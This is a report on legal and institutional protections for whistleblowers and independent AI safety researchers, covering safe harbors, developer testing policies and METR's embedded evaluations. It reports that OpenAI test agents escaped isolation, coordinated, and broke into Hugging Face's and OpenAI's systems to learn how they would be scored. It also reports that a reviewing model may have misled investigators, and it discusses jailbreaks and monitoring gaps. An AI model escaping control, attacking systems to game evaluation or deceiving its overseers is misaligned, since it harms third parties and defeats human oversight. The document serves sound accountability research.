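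A low win rate doesn't prove that a law has no effect, because the rate leaves out companies that decided not to retaliate. If an employer keeps a whistleblower to avoid a complaint, nobody files one. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare reporting or misconduct before and after a change in the law.

### Two cases about a few words

Dodd-Frank also gives whistleblowers a stronger right to sue over retaliation than Sarbanes-Oxley does. They can go straight to federal court, usually have six years to do so, and can recover double their lost wages. But Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

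Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate company Digital Realty, told only senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the act didn't protect him, because he hadn't told the SEC before he lost his job. The SEC had interpreted the act more broadly, but the Court thought the act's definition of a whistleblower ruled out that interpretation. Somers had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

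Under the ruling, an employee who raises a problem with their manager first, as many companies would prefer, has only the weaker protection of Sarbanes-Oxley if the company fires them the next day. To get the stronger protection, they have to inform the government before the company has had a chance to fix the problem.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) was about whether a whistleblower must prove that his employer intended to retaliate. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, said that colleagues had pressed him to change his independent analysis. He reported this and lost his job in 2012. According to Employment Law Worldview, the trial judge told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision to fire him. The jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court threw out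 the verdict in 2022 because the judge hadn't required Murray to prove retaliatory intent.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. An employee must prove that the report contributed to the company's decision, but not that the company wanted to punish them for it. This helps employees because managers rarely put such a motive in writing. A manager can therefore break the law by firing a whistleblower without any ill will, for example, because the rest of the team no longer gets along with them.

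In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, this time over the words "tended to affect". The judges reasoned that a report might tend to affect a decision without actually contributing to it. Murray faced a possible second trial thirteen years after his dismissal.

### Paying for information

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. Whistleblowers can report anonymously through a lawyer, and they don't need to have suffered retaliation to receive an award.

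The program pays large amounts to a small number of people. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports awards of more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million. The SEC refused awards to 275 others, in some cases because its staff had never used their information. Awards had totaled $255 million the previous year, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but an employee who sees these figures may doubt they will ever receive a reward.

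The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. As with reports of software flaws, the total is a poor measure of how many were useful.

The False Claims Act, which gives whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers, allows a better test of whether rewards work. These rewards are much more available in health care than in most other industries because the government is a major customer there. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds in their sample but only 14 percent of the frauds elsewhere.

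This could be because health-care employees feel a stronger duty to protect the public or are closer to the executives who commit fraud. Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees exposed more frauds in regulated industries generally, and adjusted for the number of management layers in each industry's companies, but the gap between health care and other industries remained. Health care also had a smaller proportion of frivolous suits, contrary to the fear that rewards attract false accusations. But employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample, so a few cases could change the percentages a lot.

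Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos later studied cash rewards directly, also using suits under the False Claims Act. They found that when the financial incentives were greater, whistleblowers filed more suits, the government investigated for longer, and a higher percentage of suits ended in settlement. This suggests that rewards did not mainly attract baseless claims. The two studies therefore support similar conclusions using different methods, but both concern fraud against the government, where a successful case produces money to share with the whistleblower.

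### Agreements that keep people quiet

An employee who stays silent for fear of breaking a contract can't help the SEC or collect a reward. Since 2011, an SEC rule has prohibited anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the agency's staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one.

The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. During internal investigations, KBR had asked witnesses to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission from its lawyers. The SEC didn't know of anyone the statement had stopped from reporting, but it considered the wording enough to break the rule. KBR paid $130,000 and changed the statement to say that employees could report to the government without asking the company.

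Later penalties were much larger. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements it had asked some customers to sign when settling with them. The agreements let customers answer questions from the SEC but barred them from contacting it themselves.

This approach prevents some harm that a retaliation complaint can't remedy, because the SEC can act before anyone has lost a job or even tried to report. It protects only communication with the SEC, so it doesn't help an employee who wants to warn a journalist, a customer or an outside researcher.

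### Jobs, income and anonymity

The direct evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley made employees speak up more is weak. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 18 percent of the frauds not exposed by the company itself before the act, and 13 percent after it. They suggest that keeping a job may be little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun them or whose company goes bankrupt after the fraud comes out.

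But a falling proportion doesn't mean that fewer employees spoke up. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent at the same time, perhaps because the act also changed their responsibilities. If employees exposed 9 of 50 frauds before a law, and 9 of 69 afterwards because auditors had become more active, the employees' share would fall from 18 to 13 percent. The study also covered only about two years after the act.

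Moberly's 2012 article describes an experiment in which financial professionals read about a hypothetical fraud and said whether they would report it. Those told about Sarbanes-Oxley's protections were much more willing to report, even when retaliation seemed likely. This suggests that people take legal protection seriously when they know about it, although saying they would report a hypothetical fraud is much easier than reporting a real one.

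State laws provide stronger evidence. American employers can normally fire people without giving a reason, but many states made an exception that stops them from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) used states' adoption of this exception to estimate its effect. It found that the exception substantially reduced injuries and explained 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

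A right to sue can change what employers do, even though few employees win under Sarbanes-Oxley. We can't tell how much of the fall in injuries came from whistleblowing, because the exception also protected workers who claimed compensation. Injuries are also harder to hide than accounting fraud, and the difference between the two laws may lie partly in how employees enforce them.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income employees lose if they are dismissed. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid.

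The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. That fits the explanation that employees had been afraid of losing their jobs. If higher benefits had just coincided with stricter inspections, for example, complaints should also have risen in companies that treated their employees well.

Unemployment benefits have practical advantages over a retaliation claim. They can start soon after a dismissal, and the employee doesn't have to show that the company fired them for speaking up. They don't make up for a bad reference or a ruined career, but they reduce C in the decision rule without anyone having to predict what a court will do.

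Anonymity could reduce p, the chance of punishment, by making it harder for an employer to identify the whistleblower. Sarbanes-Oxley requires public companies to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously to the board's audit committee. In the 27 cases that Dyck and colleagues examined, 37 percent of the employees concealed their identity, although the study's introduction puts this at 45 percent. Either figure suggests that many whistleblowers value anonymity, but we can't infer from either whether they would have stayed silent without it. A manager may also be able to guess who sent a report if only a few people knew about the problem.

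Internal reporting can solve a problem before anyone needs the government. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports that employees of US public companies had made through internal systems run by one large provider. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's use of its system, which is a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 percent lower settlements over three years.

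Many internal reports are therefore not necessarily a bad sign for a company. But Stubben and Welch's result doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. A reporting system also achieves little if managers ignore the reports. After the 2008 financial crisis, an investigative reporter found more than sixty former employees of twenty financial institutions who said they had reported mortgage fraud internally, according to Moberly.

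Of these protections, money and income security have the strongest evidence of increasing reporting. The state laws give good reason to think that a right to sue deters some employers. The rules on proof clearly affect who wins a case, but no study appears to have isolated their effect on who speaks up. The main evidence for anonymity is that whistleblowers use it.

The evidence on rewards may be the hardest to apply to AI, because rewards are paid out of penalties, and a safety problem that breaks no law leads to no penalty. Income security doesn't depend on a penalty, so an evaluator who could count on a year's salary after a dismissal would have less to fear from reporting a dangerous model, whether or not its developer had broken the law.

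## Outside researchers who test commercial AI models

Most outsiders who test commercial AI models use ordinary customer accounts, and their most immediate worry is that the developer will close those accounts. A guaranteed year's salary would not help them, because the developer never employed them.

Accounts matter more in research on AI models than in research on earlier internet services. Longpre and colleagues point out that people can use a search engine without an account and can see what strangers post on social media. The leading AI models require an account, so their developers control who can study them. Outsiders also can't see a model's answers to other users unless those users share them.

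### What the terms forbid

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as generating hate speech or instructions for weapons. The terms of service make this list part of the customer's contract, so violating the policy gives the company grounds to close the account or sue. Testing safeguards can itself violate the policy, because the obvious way to find out whether a model will produce forbidden content is to ask for it.

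OpenAI's terms forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy forbids bypassing a model's guardrails to obtain harmful output without the company's prior authorization. The 2025 policy of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, makes an exception for official red-teamers and anyone else who has the company's approval.

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime. A researcher who logs in with her own password and types forbidden questions resembles the police sergeant in *Van Buren*, who used a valid login for a forbidden purpose and did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But no court appears to have decided whether getting past a model's safeguards counts as unauthorized access. A developer could argue that a tester who does so has entered an off-limits area. The tester could reply that she opened no file or database and only received text that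 the model was able to write. Her position is weaker after a ban, because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission. Opening another account under a different name then looks much more like unauthorized access.

A company can also accuse a tester of hacking without suing over it. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. The newspaper's lawyer said it had simply used ChatGPT to look for copies of its own work.

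The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research gives AI testers only limited reassurance because it covers testing for security flaws. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a suicidal teenager is dangerous even if nobody has hacked it, but a prosecutor might not consider the bad advice a security flaw.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues worried that AI companies would treat researchers as social media companies had. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. In 2023, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them, according to a news report that Longpre and colleagues cite.

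A review of seven AI companies' policies as of March 2024 gave only Cohere, a Canadian developer, full credit for a legal safe harbor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got partial credit, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney got none. The existing promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. They generally did not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, or tests for hate speech and misinformation. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney were found to have an appeals process.

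Most of the suspensions that Longpre and colleagues knew of remain anonymous, so nobody else can check how many there were or what led to them. The exception is that of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the proposal and found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. In its terms, the company also warned users who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

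Other companies were more relaxed about enforcement. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's as often lax, although many researchers still hesitated to test its models. Researchers therefore can't tell from the terms alone whether a ban is likely. Some avoided the problem by testing Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run on their own computers without an account that Meta could suspend. But testing a downloaded model doesn't show how well the safeguards work in a different commercial product with millions of users.

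The proposal includes wording that a company could adopt. Its legal safe harbor contains much the same promises as HackerOne's Gold Standard but extends them to any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids.

The technical safe harbor is weaker. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to limit research just because the results might hurt its interests. A promise of reasonable efforts is realistic because an automatic filter will sometimes block the wrong person, but it makes researchers depend heavily on the appeals process.

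In return, researchers would have to stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or violate anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report the problem immediately and delete their copies.

Researchers' disclosure duties come from computer security and don't always suit AI. A software company can often fix a bug within 90 days, after which publishing the details does little harm. A model's tendency to give dangerous advice may be much harder to remove. The researcher then has to choose between keeping quiet about a danger that users still face and publishing details that others could misuse.

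Longpre and colleagues object most strongly to letting a company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time, because the company could withdraw its protection after an embarrassing finding. Under their proposal, researchers' conduct would be judged against published rules, and a court would make the final decision in a lawsuit. They took this idea from an earlier proposal for social media research, which would protect people based on their conduct rather than who they are.

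A court can settle a lawsuit, but a researcher is unlikely to sue over a closed account worth a few hundred dollars. For bans, the proposal therefore relies either on outside organizations to approve researchers beforehand or on a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

### The letter and OpenAI's response

The proposal came out alongside an open letter asking AI companies to adopt both safe harbors. More than 350 people eventually signed, including AI researchers, lawyers and journalists. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought OpenAI still hadn't made clear which activities it would protect.

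This is the clearest sign that the campaign changed a large developer's policy. The campaign changed OpenAI's legal promise, but the researchers' own accounts suggested that bans were the more common problem. No study appears to have examined whether people tested OpenAI's models more after the change.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had helped write the proposal, then made their case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). They argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. They noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect and reward security research but had not yet done the same for research on AI safety.

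### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

A copyright exemption would protect researchers from every company, whether or not the company agreed. In 2023 the Copyright Office received a request for an exemption that would let researchers break digital locks to study bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The proposal grew to include other research on whether AI systems are trustworthy, such as tests for harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting good-faith AI research.

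So did Tim Boucher, who researches online trust and safety. He wrote that a service had banned him for the kind of testing the exemption was meant to protect.

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI security research from section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that the Librarian saw too little evidence that the ban had significantly deterred researchers. The Copyright Office attributed much of the researchers' difficulty to companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

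The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Office's reasoning "good news" for researchers because it clarified that common AI research techniques alone don't violate section 1201. If the Office is right, most people who test a model by typing prompts don't need an exemption. A court could still disagree, and someone who breaks encryption to copy a model's software might still need one.

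Boucher's experience supports the Office's view of the problem. The exemption would have given him a defense against a copyright claim, but the service could still have banned him. Refusing the exemption therefore hurt researchers less than it might seem, but it left them without clear protection for techniques that do involve bypassing a digital lock.

The next exemptions will take effect in October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due in August 2026, and the Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its overview mentions only requests about repair, so it is unclear whether any of the ten classes concerns AI research. The first round of comments closes on December 7, 2026.

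The exemption for security research looks likely to continue, because the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing it. If the Librarian of Congress agrees, researchers can rely on it until October 2030.

### A standard way to report AI flaws

A researcher who finds a dangerous behavior also needs to know whom to tell and what to include in the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard AI flaw report, similar to those security researchers send to software companies. It would identify the system and version, describe the behavior and how to reproduce it, and explain which policy the behavior violates and whom it could harm.

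A report such as "Your chatbot gave dangerous advice" is hard to investigate because a model can give different answers to the same question, and developers often update their models. If the report includes the date, the model version and the full conversation, the developer can try to reproduce the problem. If that fails, it can check whether an update has already changed the model's behavior.

The 2025 paper also asks companies to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to protect the people who send them. It recommends a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect, because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. Without one, a researcher may have to find the right contact at each company and rely on a separate legal promise from each.

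If the US government's platform for security reports is any guide, developers would receive many useful reports and even more poor ones. A standard form could make the reports quicker to sort, but someone would still have to read them and decide which problems were serious.

### HackerOne's promise for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026), a standard text that organizations can adopt to authorize good-faith testing of their AI systems and protect the testers. CyberScoop reports that Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, described it as building on the Justice Department's policy and the company's Gold Standard. The new text extends similar protection to researchers who study AI safety and other unintended behavior, so they no longer have to argue that a harmful answer is a security flaw.

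Like the Gold Standard, the text waives conflicting terms of service. This removes one reason for a ban but does not appear to guarantee that an account will stay open. An automatic filter could still close it, and the researcher would have to persuade the company that the waiver applied. Disputes over good faith may also be hard to settle. HackerOne advises security researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. AI researchers could do the same, but they have fewer established practices to guide the answer.

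None of the largest US developers appears to have announced adopting the text. A company that already runs a HackerOne program could adopt it fairly easily, so the effort of writing a policy is probably not the obstacle. A company might reasonably worry that a broad promise would also attract people who want harmful answers for their own use.

### Five companies' policies

The table below compares policies the companies had published by early 2026. Entries marked 2024 come from Longpre and colleagues' review. Companies can revise these policies at any time, so researchers should check the current wording before relying on it.

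| Company | Promise not to sue | Promise not to ban | Do safety flaws count? | Who judges good faith? | Appeal against a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for security research and academic research on model safety | None stated | Some do, but its public bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks | OpenAI | To OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Yes, for security research | None stated | Only in separate programs for selected testers | Anthropic, at its sole discretion (2024) | To Anthropic |
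| Google | No safe harbor credited (2024) | None stated | Not in its AI bounty, which sends complaints about harmful answers to product feedback | Google | To Google |
| Meta | Yes, for security research | None stated | Only if they involve a security or privacy problem | Meta, at its sole discretion (2024) | To Meta |
| xAI | None apparent for safety research | None stated | Testers need permission to bypass safeguards | xAI | No published process apparent |

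The companies are much more willing to promise not to sue researchers than to promise not to ban them. Promising not to sue changes little for a company that never intended to. A company that promised not to ban researchers would have to recognize them among millions of users and perhaps tolerate behavior that its filters are meant to stop.

AI companies also treat reports of security bugs better than reports of harmful answers. OpenAI, for example, invites outsiders to report bugs and security flaws in its systems. In March 2026 it added a public bounty for some safety problems, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's data.

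OpenAI and Anthropic have paid selected testers to look for jailbreaks that defeat their protections against biological weapons. These programs give people explicit permission to do some of the riskiest testing. But the company chooses the participants and the subject, and OpenAI's 2025 program required a confidentiality agreement. Such programs may be of little use to a researcher who wants to study a different danger or publish the results freely.

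### One dangerous answer under five policies

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot what to do about sudden chest pain. It usually tells her to call an ambulance, but in one long conversation it advises waiting until morning. She asked an ordinary health question and didn't try to bypass anything, so she can probably report the answer to any of the five companies with little risk.

But one bad answer doesn't show how common the problem is. If the chatbot gives this advice in 4 percent of long conversations, a researcher who runs 25 of them has about a 36 percent chance of never seeing it. If she runs 1,000, she can estimate the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. She may also want to know whether a user could push the chatbot into giving such advice more often. If she tests its safeguards with hundreds of automated conversations, the company's filters may flag them as misuse.

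OpenAI's promise not to sue probably covers a researcher who works at a university and follows the disclosure policy. An independent nurse who runs the same test might not count as an academic. OpenAI could close either person's account by mistake, and that person would have to appeal to OpenAI. The public safety bounty probably wouldn't pay for the finding, because nobody has hijacked an agent or stolen any data.

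Anthropic accepts reports of harmful answers, but its promise of legal protection for security research doesn't clearly cover the tests that uncover them. The researcher would need permission before trying to bypass the model's guardrails. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks wouldn't help her because it covers a narrow set of catastrophic risks.

Google would direct a researcher who had run 1,000 test conversations to the feedback button in its product, which suits a single complaint but offers no obvious protection for testing on that scale. Meta's bug bounty would exclude her finding unless the chatbot had also exposed private data or created a security problem. xAI would require her to get its permission before testing whether she could bypass its safeguards.

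HackerOne's safe harbor text would improve her legal position with any of the five developers that adopted it, because it would cover research into harmful answers and wouldn't require her to have a university job, but she could still lose her account. The safest course under the present policies is to report the single answer and stop there, but that gives the developer much weaker evidence than a careful study would.

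### Tests that can produce illegal images

A company's promise offers little protection if the test itself may be a crime. The clearest example is testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, because the tester may create an illegal image if the safeguards fail. Longpre and colleagues warn that even asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some places, whatever the tester's purpose.

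Developers have strong reasons to want such tests. In January 2026 several governments investigated xAI after users got its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people, including children. The UK's Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, said in November 2025 that its reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year.

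That month the UK government introduced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorized testers check whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images. Ministers could authorize organizations such as AI developers and child-protection charities, and set conditions for the tests. The amendment also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent.

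The government said it would consult experts on how to prevent illegal images from leaking and protect testers' well-being. Authorization would let developers look for problems before they release a model, instead of waiting for abusive images to appear online. It wouldn't cover a volunteer who investigates a model at home.

Parliament passed the bill in 2026, but ministers have to make regulations before anyone can be authorized to run tests under the act. It isn't clear that any authorized tests have begun. The children's charity NSPCC argued that developers should have to test their models, but the provision only permits testing, which removes a legal obstacle for companies that want to do it.

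US federal law does not appear to offer an equivalent authorization. It generally treats a computer-generated image as child sexual abuse material if an ordinary viewer couldn't distinguish it from a real one. A narrow defense exists for someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This may help a person who comes across an image by accident, but it is a poor basis for research that deliberately tests whether a model will make such images.

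Researchers in the United States can use indirect tests that avoid creating illegal images, but these leave some uncertainty about what the model would produce. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments provide clear guidelines and protection for such testing. They note that guaranteeing protection from prosecution may require a statute, although a policy like the Justice Department's could reduce the risk.

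A narrow authorization like the British one seems better than a general exemption. Abuse images can harm real children, especially if the model uses a real child's face, and a general exemption would give offenders an easy excuse. The government can also require approved organizations to use secure systems and delete the images, which it could hardly enforce against everyone with an account.

### Why developers restrict testing

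Developers have good reasons not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers and 900 malicious users send similar prompts, and a filter catches 90 percent of each group. The company suspends 90 researchers and 810 malicious users. If it then restores the account of anyone who claims to be a researcher, and half of the suspended malicious users falsely claim to be one, it lets 405 of them back in along with the 90 researchers.

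Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, charities or government bodies vet researchers before they start. The US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and models, could coordinate this. Each organization would approve its own researchers and give them access under its name, so the developer could trace any misuse to the organization. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary in a similar arrangement for research on its social media data.

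Letting partner organizations approve researchers would spare developers from vetting each one and make it harder for developers to favor friendly researchers. But a partner held responsible for misuse may approve only the safest projects, and researchers would then keep avoiding the same dangerous subjects. Developers could also choose only partners that rarely criticize them. Longpre and colleagues recognize this danger and want the partners to include independent nonprofits and universities outside the United States.

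The proposal also outlines pre-registration, in which a researcher files a plan before testing. The plan could name the account and describe the tests, their approximate number and how the researcher will store any harmful answers. If a filter later flags the account, a reviewer can compare its activity with the plan. For example, a request for working weapon instructions would look suspicious if the plan described a study of medical advice.

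Pre-registration could also warn the developer about an embarrassing test. The developer might then fix the specific examples before the researcher starts, but not the wider problem. An outside organization could prevent this by keeping the plan confidential and confirming only that the researcher had registered one. It would still need enough technical knowledge to judge whether the plan was reasonable.

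OpenAI and Anthropic already give some users access to otherwise restricted capabilities for cybersecurity work after verifying their identity or purpose. These programs mainly help people who use AI to test other software, but they show that a company can treat approved accounts differently without weakening its safeguards for everyone. An equivalent for safety research seems feasible, although researchers using approved accounts might no longer see how the model treats ordinary users.

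No vetting system will catch every mistake, so researchers also need a fair way to challenge a ban. Longpre and colleagues would prefer an independent review, with published criteria and reasons for each decision. The reviewer would have to see the conversations that triggered the ban, and these may contain dangerous information. The developer may also not want to reveal exactly how its filters work. A confidential process could deal with both concerns, and the reviewer could still publish how often they disagreed with the developer.

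The review also has to be quick. OpenAI took 11 days to restore the account of the man who had examined his own television, and a delay like that could ruin a study of a model that the company is about to replace. During the appeal, the developer could block only the most hazardous capabilities and let the researcher use the rest of the account. But if the reviewer can only make recommendations, the company still decides whether to restore the account.

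## Evaluators working under contract or license inside AI companies

Evaluators invited by a developer have little reason to fear a ban or a lawsuit, because the developer has agreed to the tests. But they can still have very little independence, because the developer decides what they can see, how long the work lasts and often what can be made public afterwards.

In the most common arrangement, a developer gives an outside organization access to a model shortly before release. The evaluators send it test questions over the internet, as a customer's software would. Charnock and colleagues point out that this reveals little about what happens inside the company, such as whether anyone notices when one of its own AI agents does something it shouldn't. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites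 reports that developers have withheld details about their models and demanded results on very short deadlines. An evaluator who had only three days can truthfully report finding nothing serious, and readers may mistake that for evidence that the model is safe.

Embedded assessments solve part of this problem by bringing evaluators into the company's offices. METR carried out the first two, under terms that still gave the developer considerable control.

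### Three weeks at Anthropic

The METR employee who tested Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026 found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Anthropic fixed one of them, a bug that had left some agent activity unmonitored, in less than 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues report METR's view that some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know the company's infrastructure, which is a good argument for letting evaluators work inside AI companies.

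The public learned much less than Anthropic did. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some METR staff received a redacted version. METR's public post said that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in a risk report Anthropic had published. Colleagues who had seen only the redacted version had to rely partly on one person's judgment for that conclusion. The secrecy had a good reason, since the missing details could help an agent or an attacker avoid the monitoring.

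Anthropic had not committed to a second assessment, and METR's public account describes no procedure in case the company refused to fix something.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its live systems, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

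OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate AI agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The original plan was a two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps.

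The extra visits gave the investigators much more evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end they had about 1,300, from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI provided the additional material voluntarily and could have ended the investigation after two days.

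OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which covered only events from June 26 to July 13. That scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its planned fixes. The investigators had no direct access to data in OpenAI's systems and couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved.

Three investigators had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered roughly 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. They would have needed much more time, or a capable model from another company, to avoid this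 weakness.

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

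METR said in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with developers and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. This is probably the best evidence that evaluators feel pressure even when nobody threatens them, though it doesn't prove that METR softened any particular finding. A promise not to sue could not have relieved the pressure, because METR was worried about losing access for itself and other investigators.

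### What the companies promised in September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies also promised in an agreement with the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

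Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work at the company. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications, but it can still require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

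OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and accepts that the agreements may satisfy the White House commitment, but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. METR and a Redwood employee had already carried out another three-week assessment at OpenAI, this time of OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR published the results in October, the same month OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had dealt with METR.

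| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days in three visits | Ongoing |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behavior in one incident | Models, safety practices and incidents |
| Developer's control over publication | Full report stayed private | Could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | No veto; redactions in set categories |

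### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's relationship with METR shows that access and publication are separate matters. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of its risk report, where it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR had read the private version and calculated from one of its main indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

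In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who had seen only the public report would have struggled to reach that conclusion.

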